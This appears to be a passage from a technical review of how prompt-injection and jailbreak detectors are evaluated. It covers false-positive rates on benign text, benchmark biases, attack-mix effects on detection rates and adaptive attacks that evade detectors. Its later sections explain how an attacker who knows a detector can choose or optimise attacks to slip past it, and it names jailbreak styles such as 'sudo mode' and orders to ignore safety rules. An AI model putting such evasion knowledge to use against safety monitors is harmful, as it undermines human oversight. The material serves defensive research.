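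When a safeguard triggers on Fable 5, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, so a false alarm usually harms the user less than a refusal would. This makes *a* smaller in the formula above, which justifies a lower threshold. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company expected many false positives on biology questions and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic, which corresponds to a very large *m*. Anthropic made a similar tradeoff with a new cybersecurity classifier, which flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, according to *Redeploying Fable 5*.

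Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company's newest cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer false positives than before. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 help users find software vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them. Allowing a whole category of requests reduces the number of wrongly blocked users even if the classifier gets no better at telling attacks from benign text, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how much the classifier improved.

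## Benign text that detectors flag

Detectors flag some kinds of benign text far more often than others, and the kinds depend on the feature that the detector uses. Researchers call a benign input that shares surface features with attacks a hard negative. The same input can be hard for one detector and easy for another:

| Benign input | Detectors that tend to flag it | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
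| Text in less common languages, code, serial numbers | Perplexity filters | The scoring model finds the tokens improbable |
| Messages of one or two words | Perplexity filters | A single odd token dominates the average |
| "Can I ignore this warning?" | Trained injection classifiers | "Ignore" is common in injections |
| "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" | Some hidden-layer detectors, language models used as judges | Words about crime make the prompt resemble harmful requests |
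| Database records, confirmation messages | Injection classifiers trained on ordinary prompts | Field names and markup look unlike the benign training text |

Adding prompt length as a feature reduces false positives on short messages, but it doesn't help with a long email in a language that was rare in the scoring model's training data. A perplexity filter may flag that email and pass an English question about shoplifting, while a classifier trained on English attacks may flag the question and pass the email. An operator who blocks everything that either detector flags will inconvenience two different groups of users.

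### Trigger words and NotInject

Li and Liu (2024) built the NotInject benchmark in *InjecGuard* to measure how often injection detectors flag harmless text because of individual words. They compared word frequencies in injections and benign prompts, and picked out the words that ranked much higher among the injections. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise then removed words with no real connection to attacks. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless prompts containing one, two or three of the remaining trigger words, with 113 prompts for each number, and the researchers checked them by hand.

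Every prompt in NotInject is benign, so a detector's accuracy on it is the share of prompts it doesn't flag. The four open injection detectors that Li and Liu tested scored between 0.9% and 56.6%, while random guessing would score 50%. The next table converts the detectors' accuracies into the share of texts flagged. Its ordinary benign prompts and attacks come from other benchmarks.

| Detector | Ordinary benign prompts flagged | NotInject prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
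|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 73.2% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 65.4% | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard (commercial) | 9.1% | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o, asked to judge each prompt | 9.2% | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 14.3% | 12.7% | 77.4% |

The first three detectors also flag about two thirds or more of ordinary benign prompts, so trigger words explain only part of their failure. The effect of trigger words is clearer in ProtectAI v2, whose false positive rate triples on NotInject. That rate nearly equals the share of attacks it catches, so its flag on a prompt with trigger words is almost no evidence of an attack. Llama Guard 3 flags almost no NotInject prompts, but it also misses 72% of the attacks.

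Li and Liu trained their own detector, InjecGuard, with a mitigation they call Mitigating Over-defense for Free (MOF). After a first round of training, they gave the model every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an injection, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 benign prompts from random combinations of the flagged tokens, and Li and Liu retrained the model from scratch with these prompts included.

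| Training | NotInject prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Basic data | 24.8% | 70.2% |
| With 435 extra attacks in formats such as email and CSV | 35.7% | 76.0% |
| The same, with a standard method against learned shortcuts | 13.3% | 65.5% |
| The same, with MOF instead | 12.7% | 77.4% |

The extra attacks made up less than 1% of the training data but raised the false positive rate on NotInject by 11 percentage points. The standard remedy brought the rate back down, but the share of attacks missed rose from 24.0% to 34.5%. MOF lowered the false positive rate slightly further without that increase in missed attacks. The model had to be retrained from scratch, because the existing model still flagged 31.9% of NotInject after further training on the new prompts.

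MOF doesn't train on NotInject, but GPT-4o-mini wrote both MOF's training prompts and NotInject's prompts, each from one to three suspicious words. NotInject is therefore a favourable test of MOF.

Several newer guard models do much better on NotInject, although trigger words still affect them. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Granite flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5%, and WildGuard's from 0.9% to 2.7%. Each group has 113 prompts, so WildGuard's increase is only two prompts. A low rate can also mean that a model rarely flags actual injections, as with Llama Guard 3.

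### Hard negatives from real collections

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested whether training on hard negatives also helps with prompts that weren't written as hard negatives. They took 872 prompts about security, system prompts and related topics from three public collections of instructions and conversations. They also wrote 600 hard negatives, such as explanations of attacks and harmless role-play.

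Their best classifier, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, had an F1 of 0.988 on the standard test and flagged 1.2% of the benign prompts there. It flagged nearly a third of the prompts from public collections. Shire and Kim then added 419 written hard negatives to the training data:

| Classifier | Written prompts flagged, before and after | Public prompts flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1%, 0.1% | 31.4%, 31.0% |
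| DistilBERT | 48.4%, 1.2% | 46.1%, 39.0% |

The training almost eliminated false alarms on the written prompts but did not change DeBERTa's rate on the public ones. DistilBERT's small improvement could be due to chance, given the variation across five training runs. Using anywhere from 100 to 419 extra prompts made no consistent difference. Hard negatives drawn from the public collections might have worked better, but Shire and Kim did not try them.

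A different threshold wouldn't solve the problem either. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 32% of all hard negatives a score of at least 0.9, well within the range of attack scores. To keep F1 at 0.95 or higher, the classifier had to flag at least 22.6% of the public prompts on average.

Shire and Kim could inspect the learned weights only in their simplest detector, a logistic regression on words and word pairs. "Disregard", "guidelines", "hidden" and "system" all counted strongly towards an attack. Terms for overriding instructions appeared in 22.7% of the benign public prompts. The detector gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists role hijacking, though a developer trying to prevent attacks might ask for this. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the public prompts that used phrasing such as "act as a" or "run the following script", and 25% of the rest.

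These prompts were deliberately chosen to be difficult, so an operator shouldn't expect to block a third of normal traffic. The rates are more relevant to a service for programmers or security staff, whose everyday questions resemble the test prompts.

### Tool outputs without any instructions

An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email search, also reads text that no user wrote. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Zhuowen Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors on such text. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks without inserting any attacks, so everything the tools returned was benign.

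One of the fifteen was PIGuard, InjecGuard's successor, which gave the same scores as InjecGuard on every input. On the AgentDojo benchmark, it flagged 29.5% of 339 outputs. A task fails if the detector blocks any of its outputs, so PIGuard would have stopped 59.8% of the 97 tasks. It gave the maximum score, 1.00, to a message confirming that a password had been updated. MOF evidently did not work as well on this kind of text as it had on NotInject.

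The format caused many of the errors. In a related test that included attacks, Liu removed the field names from the outputs and left only the values, which reduced PIGuard's false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% and hardly changed the share of attacks it caught. An operator who tested ProtectAI v2 only on prose would not have seen the problem. It flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of the AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of those from the second benchmark, τ-bench.

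Some detectors, however, avoid high false-positive rates on tool outputs. Horizon-Labs, a 2026 detector trained on agent-style inputs, flagged none of the AgentDojo outputs and 0.7% of the τ-bench ones. The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.6% of the AgentDojo outputs and none from τ-bench. But it flagged 15.2% of the hard negatives in Shire and Kim's tests, so a detector that does well on tool outputs can still wrongly flag benign questions about security.

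### Questions about crime and violence

Some harmless prompts mention crime, weapons or abuse. XSTest and the larger OR-Bench collect such prompts to check whether chatbots refuse them unnecessarily, and researchers can also use them to test detectors. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* calls them pseudo-malicious prompts and uses OR-Bench to compare seven other detectors with MTK, which follows a prompt's neighbours through the model's layers.

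The researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of ordinary benign prompts, then tested the detectors on 500 OR-Bench prompts and 500 GCG jailbreaks. For the seven rivals, they repeated the test after adding OR-Bench prompts, labelled as benign, to the training data. The paper gives these results for Llama-2-7B:

| Detector | Ordinary prompts flagged | OR-Bench flagged | Jailbreaks caught | OR-Bench flagged after retraining | Jailbreaks caught after retraining |
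|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | 4% | 55% | 99% | 26% | 99% |
| HSF | 5% | 32% | 38% | 27% | 23% |
| GradCuff | 5% | 12% | 90% | 8% | 85% |
| GradSafe | 4% | 9% | 71% | 8% | 67% |
| HiddenDetect | 5% | 6% | 83% | 4% | 80% |
| SmoothLLM | 6% | 4% | 95% | 2% | 81% |
| SaP | 4% | 3% | 73% | 1% | 41% |
| MTK | 5% | 2% | 95% | | |

MTK has the best combination of results, catching 95% of the jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of the OR-Bench ones. The paper attributes the failures of other detectors to surface cues and shallow features, such as embeddings from a single layer. That explanation fits HSF, which uses only the last layer, but not SelfDefend, which asks GPT-3.5 to judge the text and had the highest rate. HiddenDetect and SaP both use hidden layers, and their rates were similar on OR-Bench and ordinary prompts.

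Retraining reduced false alarms for every competing detector, but six of the seven caught fewer jailbreaks afterward. SaP's detection rate fell the most, from 73% to 41%. SelfDefend's false positive rate halved while it still caught 99% of jailbreaks, which weakens the paper's argument that better training data can't make up for a poor representation.

MTK's reference bank also contains OR-Bench prompts, which make up a quarter of its benign half. This probably explains why MTK flagged OR-Bench prompts less often than ordinary ones, but the comparison did not include a version of MTK without OR-Bench prompts in its bank. Given the results of Shire and Kim, the 2% figure needs confirmation on pseudo-malicious prompts from another source, such as XSTest.

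### How an average hides one group

A detector's overall false positive rate is the average of the rates for different groups of users, weighted by how much benign text each group sends. Suppose group A sends 95% of the benign queries and group B, perhaps people writing in a less common language, sends 5%. The last two rows assume that 0.1% of each group's traffic consists of attacks and that the detector catches 80% of them.

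| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign queries | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 10% | 0.98% |
| False alarms | 475 | 500 | 975 |
| Attacks caught | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Flags per attack caught | 7 | 126 | 13 |

The operator sees an overall false-positive rate just under 1%, but group B gets more than half of the false alarms. If errors are independent, someone in group B who sends 20 benign queries has an 88% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with about 10% for someone in group A.

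A random test sample gives little information about the smaller group. Among 2,000 benign queries, only about 100 would come from group B. If the detector flagged ten of them, the 95% confidence interval for group B's false positive rate would run from about 5% to 18%. The operator could give group B a higher threshold, but the detector would then miss more attacks written in that group's language.

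Shire and Kim found a similar imbalance between subjects. They tested a logistic regression on 250 benign texts of each type, and it flagged 25.2% of legal texts, 1.2% of financial texts, 0.4% of code and no medical texts. The average, 6.7%, is not close to the rate for any of the four. DistilBERT also flagged about 25% of legal texts on average, but its rate varied widely between training runs on the same data, so two companies could train the same detector and flag legal texts at quite different rates.

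There is less evidence on how detection varies by language. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) compares prompts in several languages with a fixed collection in English. With one embedding model, AUROC on the hardest benchmark ranged from 0.64 to 0.51 depending on the language, so in the worst case the scores were nearly useless. An AUROC that low could mean more false alarms for speakers of that language, more missed attacks, or both.

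*Sentra-Guard* (2025) reports false positive rates for five languages, all below 2.1%, including 2.0% for Arabic with the model Mistral 7B. These are the developers' own figures and need checking. The paper reports 24,144 correct decisions out of 24,145, which implies one error, but it also lists eight errors.

### Human review

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* discusses sending a detector's uncertain cases to a person or a more expensive model. This helps only if the prompts the detector gets wrong receive intermediate scores. In the DeBERTa run described above, only about 5% of the hard negatives scored between 0.1 and 0.9. If the system sent those to a reviewer and automatically blocked everything above 0.9, nearly a third of the hard negatives would still be blocked without review, so the reviewer would have to see high-scoring prompts too.

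People can probably recognise most of these mistakes. Two annotators independently checked 200 of the hard negatives for Shire and Kim, and agreed in 199 cases on whether the prompt was benign. The larger problem is the number of flags. In the two-group example, reviewers would have to read 1,055 flagged queries to find 80 attacks, which would take about 35 hours at two minutes each. Once they learned that flags on group B's messages are almost always wrong, they might start approving those messages without reading closely and miss the four real attacks among them.

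Attackers can also provoke false alarms to discredit a detector, as Rusert demonstrated in 2025. Moderators lose time and stop trusting the flags, and the company may pay for a replacement or abandon detection. A sudden rise in false alarms is therefore worth investigating before anyone raises the threshold or turns the detector off.

An operator can use reviewers' decisions to estimate a separate false positive rate for each language and subject, if it records the language and subject of each flagged message and counts how much traffic falls into each group. The messages that reviewers clear are also hard negatives from the service's own traffic, a kind of training data that Shire and Kim did not test.

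## How the attack mix changes the reported accuracy

A detection rate measured on several kinds of attack depends on the proportion of each kind in the test. Two tests of the same detector can therefore give very different rates, even if no attacker tries to evade it.

### An average over attack types

Suppose a test contains n attacks, nᵢ of them of type i, and the detector catches a share tᵢ of that type. It catches Σ nᵢtᵢ attacks in total, and dividing by n gives

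TPR = Σ wᵢtᵢ, where wᵢ = nᵢ/n.

The overall TPR is the average of the per-type rates, weighted by each type's share of the test. For example, take a detector that catches 99% of optimised suffixes and 10% of fluent attacks:

| Attacks in the test | Calculation | Overall TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 90% suffixes, 10% fluent | 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 10% | 90.1% |
| 10% suffixes, 90% fluent | 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 10% | 18.9% |

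The detector, its threshold and its false positive rate are the same in both rows. AUROC is also an average weighted by each type's share of the attacks, because that share is the probability that a random attack is of that type. The overall TPR always lies between the lowest and highest per-type rates, so an operator who doesn't know which of these attacks will occur can count on only the lowest rate, 10%.

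The attack mix can also determine which of two detectors looks better. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared several detectors on about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. One was Fomin's own linear probe, which classifies prompts by the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Extraction attacks (fourth row) are attempts to obtain hidden information such as a system prompt.

| Prompts flagged | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard | Linear probe |
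|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 59.5% |
| Injections in outside text | 37.3% | 27.4% | 53.1% |
| Extraction attacks | 100.0% | 15.2% | 68.7% |
| Benign prompts | 0.4% | 3.0% | 3.7% |

On a test with 90% harmful requests and 10% extraction attacks, Llama Guard would catch 89% and Prompt Guard 2 would catch 43%. With the proportions reversed, Llama Guard would catch 23% and Prompt Guard 2 would catch 94%. The probe would catch 65% on the first test and 68% on the second, because it detects the two types at nearly equal rates.

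Per-type rates let a reader recalculate the average for another mix, but each one is based on fewer attacks than the overall figure. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that browse the web, has only 84 malicious comments from one attack source. A TPR of 61% on those comments has a 95% confidence interval from 50% to 71%. In a test from *Beyond Pattern Matching*, a detector caught 22 of 30 injections, or 73%. There were six attacks of each type, and the detector caught all six for three types, three of the attempts to override instructions and one of the attempts to extract a system prompt. A test with only the three easiest types would have given 100%. However, catching six out of six attacks of one type is compatible with a true rate of about 61%.

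### An audit with fluent attacks only

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026) audited six defences using 100 jailbreak prompts collected from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord. The prompts use role-play, personas, hypothetical scenarios and similar framing, and none uses an optimised suffix. The researchers sent them to six open-weight models, with and without each defence, and used Llama Guard 3 to judge whether an attack had succeeded.

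The perplexity detector raised no alarms in 3,000 records at five thresholds, although 346 of those records were successful jailbreaks. This is weaker evidence than 3,000 separate tests would give, because the records are the same 100 prompts counted once for each model and threshold. The four higher thresholds add no information, since a detector that raises no alarm at its lowest threshold can't raise one at a higher threshold. By the rule of thumb for zero events, no detections among 100 prompts is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%.

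The result also depends partly on which attacks the researchers chose. They set out to study semantic jailbreaks, which they define as fluent text with perplexity in the ordinary range. Pratap and colleagues regard the outcome as a deployment failure rather than a design failure, because the filter still works on the high-perplexity attacks its designers had in mind. Alon and Kamfonas had already reported that their perplexity detector missed human-written jailbreaks. An operator who installed such a filter to stop jailbreaks in general would be using it outside its stated scope.

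The other defences that handle single prompts did little better:

| Defence | What it does | Attack success, average of six models |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.3% |
| Perplexity filter | Flags improbable text | 11.5% |
| SmoothLLM | Changes random characters in ten copies and takes a vote | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes text from the end and checks the remainder | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Masks 30% of the tokens, has the model refill them and takes a vote | 10.7% |
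| Semantic Smoothing | Rewrites the prompt seven times and takes a vote | 16.0% |

Erase-and-Check's guarantee covers a harmful request followed by a short suffix, because deleting the suffix exposes the request. A role-play jailbreak has no suffix to delete, and the attack success rate was 13.16% whether the defence deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

The smaller differences in the table may be noise. Attack success on Gemma 4 rose from 0% to 5% with the perplexity filter, but the filter can't have caused this because it can only block prompts. This variation between runs weakens the audit's claim that SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe by raising attack success from 24% to 38%. It is also unclear why Pratap and colleagues count 803 records as filtered by a "token-ratio heuristic" when the detector never fired.

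The sixth defence monitors a conversation by adding up evidence from each turn, using the same cumulative-sum test that CPD adapts. The attacks in this part of the audit spread a harmful request over four turns. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 306 (12.1%) of those. The monitor's original developers had reported a 93% defence success rate on their own benchmark. Pratap and colleagues attribute the difference to that benchmark's individual turns, which were more suspicious than the polite ones in the audit. The original work also didn't specify a rule for adding up evidence, so Pratap and colleagues had to choose one, and the two figures don't describe exactly the same detector.

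### Leaving out an attack type

A random split usually puts examples of every attack type in both the training and test data. To estimate how a detector would handle a new type, researchers can leave one type out of training and test on it.

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, did this with a fine-tuned BERT classifier. On ordinary random splits, it caught 98.3% of jailbreaks. The results for jailbreak types it had not seen were close to that:

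| Type left out of training | TPR | Change from ordinary split |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a character | 96% | −2.3 points |
| Acting as a superior model | 100% | +1.7 points |
| "Sudo mode", which claims special access | 100% | +1.7 points |
| Simulating a jailbreak | 96% | −2.3 points |
| Appealing to ethics | 92% | −6.3 points |

These small drops probably understate how hard it is to detect a truly new attack. The second, third and fourth types belong to one family, so when one of them was missing from the training data, the classifier still trained on the other two. Hawkins and colleagues give this as one reason for the near-perfect results, and note that the ethical appeals were the most distinct type. Most of the type labels came from other classifiers with an accuracy somewhat above 80%, so some prompts of the "missing" type may have stayed in the training data under another label.

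Two later tests found almost no drop. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), a detector trained without one of four attack families caught an average of 99.98% of the attacks in the missing family, with no false positives. In *BASIS* (2026), each probe was trained on one of six types of prompt injection and ranked every attack of the other five types above all the clean text. However, the leakage attacks all have the same goal, and the six injection types all plant an instruction in other text. Transfer between such similar attacks is useful, but it doesn't imply transfer between more different ones, such as from injections to persuasion.

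Alshaalan and Rodrigues also left out each of their five suffix methods in turn when testing CPD, and the F1 scores fell sharply:

| Slack | F1, ordinary split | F1, method left out |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| k = −0.5 | 0.85 | 0.51 |

With k = −0.5, however, AUROC rose only from 0.89 to 0.90. CPD has no trained features, so leaving out an attack method affects only the threshold and not how the detector scores a given prompt.

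Much of the drop in F1 probably comes from having fewer attacks in each test. The ordinary benchmark has equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, but a single method supplies only 100 to 312 attacks. Assume that each test still included all 1,012 benign prompts and that CPD had the TPR of 84% and FPR of 22% estimated earlier for LLaMA-2-7B. With 200 attacks, CPD would then catch 168 and flag about 223 benign prompts, for an F1 of 0.57. The same calculation gives an average of 0.56 across all five methods, compared with 0.82 on the balanced benchmark. On these assumptions, about three quarters of the drop at k = 0 would occur even if CPD caught every method equally well. The rest may come from thresholds that don't suit the missing method.

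### Leaving out a whole dataset

Leaving an attack type out of training doesn't remove every clue the training data shares with the test data. Prompts from one collection often have the same formatting, length and subject matter. If the attacks come from one collection and the benign prompts from another, a detector can score well by recognising the collection.

Fomin measured this by training the probe on all the datasets except one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating until every dataset had been left out. Standard cross-validation instead splits the prompts at random, so every dataset appears in both the training and test sets.

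| Model supplying the activations | AUROC, random split | AUROC, dataset left out | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 0.080 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 0.154 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 0.165 |

The AUROCs for missing datasets pool the scores of many separately trained probes. A score of 0.6 may mean something different for each probe, so part of the drop could come from combining scores on different scales rather than from poorer ranking within a dataset.

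The accuracy figures at a fixed threshold avoid that problem. For six datasets with their own test sets, leaving the dataset out of training lowered the Llama probe's accuracy by 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of business emails from the Enron collection when it had trained on other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it had not.

The results for one dataset also varied between models. On InjecAgent, a set of injections in the output of software tools, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of attacks it had never trained on, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. An operator who saw only a good result on a random split would not have known about this.

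A simple classifier using the Llama activations identified which dataset a prompt came from with 89.1% accuracy, and one using a more interpretable set of features derived from them reached 96.6%. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only benign prompts. Together these eleven supply 61% of the prompts, so a detector could label all of those correctly from the dataset alone. If it also guessed the more common label in each mixed dataset, it would be right about 90% of the time overall without recognizing any attacks.

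If a detector has learned that text formatted like an Enron email is benign, it might miss injections in emails when deployed.

Single-label datasets don't explain the whole gap, though. In five datasets that contain substantial shares of both attacks and benign prompts, accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 percentage points. Fomin also looked for features whose weights depended heavily on one dataset. The retention of feature j is

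rⱼ = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of wⱼ(without i)/wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the feature's weight after training on everything. A feature with a weight of 2.0 that falls to 0.1 when one dataset is missing has a retention of 0.05. Of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama, 14 had a retention below 0.5. Removing them changed AUROC by only 0.001, apparently because other features carried the same information, and Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on the source of their data also failed to close it.

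About 95% of the original jailbreaks in the study by Hawkins and colleagues came from one collection, so the "new" types shared a source with the training data. This may help explain why those types transferred so well. The 2026 leakage study also drew its benign training and test prompts from a single pool.

### Tests that are too easy

A nearly perfect score can be a sign that the test contains a shortcut. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) studies injections that take effect only when a trigger condition is met. The detector's AUROC was 0.9999 when the attack text stood alone. The paper warns against expecting this performance in deployment, because the score could reflect a shortcut rather than real generalisation. AUROC was 0.977 when the attacks were embedded in ordinary text and used patterns, triggers and payloads that were absent from training. In that test, the detector caught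 88.0% of attacks at a false positive rate of 4.7%.

The change was much larger for one component in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that looks for passages that differ in style from their surroundings. Its F1 fell from 1.000 in the original test to zero on 50 business documents, 30 of which contained injections in the same polite tone as the rest of the text. The full system's 73% detection rate on those documents came entirely from its other components.

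Near-duplicates split between training and test data also inflate scores. Alon and Kamfonas had an average of 21 GCG prompts per request and put about a quarter of the prompts in the test set. If they split them at random, each test prompt had about 15 others for the same request in the training set. TCAB avoids this by keeping all versions of a text in one split. Hawkins and colleagues expanded their data by translating prompts into Spanish and back and by replacing words with synonyms. If they did this before splitting the data, versions of the same jailbreak could also have ended up in both the training and test sets.

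### Which attacks stay in the test

Many researchers keep only attacks that succeeded. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent harm, but it changes the measured detection rate. For example, the failed GCG prompts that Alon and Kamfonas excluded had low perplexity, so leaving them out raised the measured detection rate of a perplexity filter.

Removing failed attacks can also lower the measured TPR. In the August audit, the conversation monitor flagged 12.1% of successful jailbreaks and 15.1% of the other conversations. Pratap and colleagues call the flags in the second group false positives, but those conversations seem to have been failed attacks. If so, the monitor's TPR over all attacks was 13.8%, and the audit did not measure false positives on ordinary conversations.

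Success also depends on the model under attack. Four of the six models in the audit refused all 100 single prompts without a defence, so a test set of successful attacks on those models would be empty. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) deals with this by calculating AUROC separately for successful and unsuccessful injections, against the same benign inputs. A detector that scores well on both is probably responding to the injection itself, while one that scores well only on successful injections may be responding to signs that the model is about to comply.

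### Thresholds that depend on the mix

The attack mix can even change the false positive rate if researchers use attacks to set the threshold. Suppose benign prompts have an average score of 0, fluent attacks 3 and optimised suffixes 6, each with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 1. The researchers tune the threshold for accuracy on equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, which puts it halfway between the two averages:

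| Attacks used for tuning | Threshold | FPR | TPR, fluent attacks | TPR, suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffixes only | 3 | 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% |
| Fluent attacks only | 1.5 | 6.7% | 93% | Over 99.9% |

Each threshold looks well chosen when the test data has the same attack mix as the tuning data. An operator who tuned the threshold on suffix attacks and then faced fluent ones would miss half of them. A threshold set at a quantile of benign scores doesn't depend on the attacks, though it still depends on which benign text is used.

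Measuring how well a detector works on new attacks requires keeping its threshold fixed while the attacks change. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested four prompt-injection detectors this way across five changes in the attacks. Some attacks got past all four detectors, one of which was a general-purpose language model asked to judge each input.

### Stating the scope of a result

A February 2026 detector shows how researchers can state the scope of a result clearly. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, looked for differences between jailbreaks and benign prompts in the internal vectors of eight language models. At each layer, they arranged the vectors in a three-way array, with one dimension for the prompt n, one for the token position t and one for the coordinate d. They then approximated each entry as a sum of 20 products:

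x(n, t, d) ≈ Σ a(n, r) × b(t, r) × c(d, r), summed over r from 1 to 20.

This gives every prompt 20 numbers, a(n, 1) to a(n, 20). A small classifier uses them to decide whether the prompt is a jailbreak. The F1 scores were high on all eight models.

Kadali and Papalexakis say in their "Attack scope" section that their data consist mainly of instruction-style jailbreaks, such as personas, role-play and orders to ignore safety rules. The data contain no GCG suffixes or PAIR prompts. Their results therefore support the claim that the method separates benign prompts from instruction-style jailbreaks, but not the broader claim that it detects fluent jailbreaks, because PAIR prompts are fluent too. They suggest that adding other attacks to the training data would extend the method, but they have not tested this. They also conclude that adversarial intent leaves stable traces inside models, which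 is a broader claim than the attacks they tested can support.

Their best-known figures, 78% of jailbreaks blocked and 94% of benign prompts preserved, come from a different experiment, which used the classifier's scores to skip certain layers of a Llama model whose safety training others had removed. They counted any garbled reply to a jailbreak as a successful block, so 78% isn't the detector's TPR. The 100 test jailbreaks also came from the same public collection as the training jailbreaks. Without a check for duplicates, some test prompts may be close copies of training prompts.

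## Detection when the attacker knows the detector

A test on a fixed set of attacks measures the average share that the detector flags. An attacker who knows the detector needs only one text that works and scores below the threshold. Let A be the set of all texts that would get this attacker the desired result. A way through exists if

min s(x) ≤ τ, taken over every x in A,

where s is the score and τ the threshold. A fixed test samples A, usually with texts written before the detector existed. Even if the detector flags all 1,000 texts in the sample, A contains many more, and the attacker can keep looking.

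### Choosing among known attacks

An attacker who knows the detector's weaknesses can lower its detection rate by choosing among existing attacks. If the detector in the earlier example catches 99% of optimised suffixes but only 10% of fluent attacks, the attacker will send only fluent attacks, and the TPR will drop to 10%.

An attack that passes the detector can still fail, because the model may refuse the request. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* therefore measures evasion success:

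evasion success = attack success rate × (1 − TPR).

Suppose suffixes produce a harmful answer 80% of the time and fluent attacks 30% of the time, and the detector misses 1% of suffixes and 90% of fluent attacks. Then 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.8% of suffixes would get past the detector and produce a harmful answer, compared with 0.30 × 0.90 = 27% of fluent attacks. The attacker should therefore choose fluent attacks, even though they produce harmful answers less often when there is no detector.

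The formula is exact only if the detector flags working and failing attacks at the same rate. If 70 of 100 attacks work and the detector flags 80 of the 100, the formula gives 14% (70% × 20%). The true figure could be anywhere from zero, if the 20 unflagged attacks all fail, to 20%, if they all work. Directly counting the attacks that both work and evade the detector avoids this uncertainty.

### An adaptive test of five detectors

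The paper compared how often attacks evaded MTK, which follows a prompt's neighbours through the model's layers, and four earlier detectors that also use the model's internals. The simulated attacker had full access to the model and the detector, and adapted GCG to each detector separately. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of 200 benign prompts. They tested the detectors on 1,000 prompts, half of them benign and half adapted jailbreaks.

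| Detector | Llama-2, attack success | Llama-2, TPR | Llama-2, evasion success | Vicuna, attack success | Vicuna, TPR | Vicuna, evasion success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 81% | 4% | 78% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| SaP | 62% | 0% | 62% | 92% | 0% | 92% |
| HSF | 67% | 28% | 48% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 57% | 12% | 50% | 81% | 0% | 81% |
| MTK | 72% | 76% | 17% | 88% | 85% | 13% |

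On Llama-2, HiddenDetect caught 83% of ordinary GCG prompts and SaP caught 73%. Against the adapted attacks, HiddenDetect flagged 4% of the jailbreaks and 9% of the benign prompts, so a flag made a prompt more likely to be benign. MTK's true positive rate fell from 95% to 76%. The paper's summary gives MTK's rate under adaptive attack as 85%, which is the better of the two results.

### When designers test their own detector

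The successful attacks on the four earlier detectors are strong evidence that those detectors have weaknesses, no matter who ran the attacks. The evidence that MTK is robust is weaker, because it shows only that the attacks its designers tried mostly failed. MTK's score depends on ranks, which an attacker can't optimise directly with gradients, so the designers attacked three approximations of the score. Those attacks may have failed because the approximations were poor rather than because the detector is strong.

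On Llama-2, they ran 27 versions of the attack. For the main comparison, they used the approximation they considered strongest, at the setting where its attack success was highest, and evasion success was 17%. Another version had slightly higher attack success (75%) and a slightly lower TPR (also 75%), so its evasion success was 19%. The difference is small, but an attacker would use the version that evades detection more often.

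MTK's average TPR over the 27 versions was also 85%, but that average is misleading. It includes six versions that no attacker would use, because they never produced a harmful answer and MTK flagged all their prompts.

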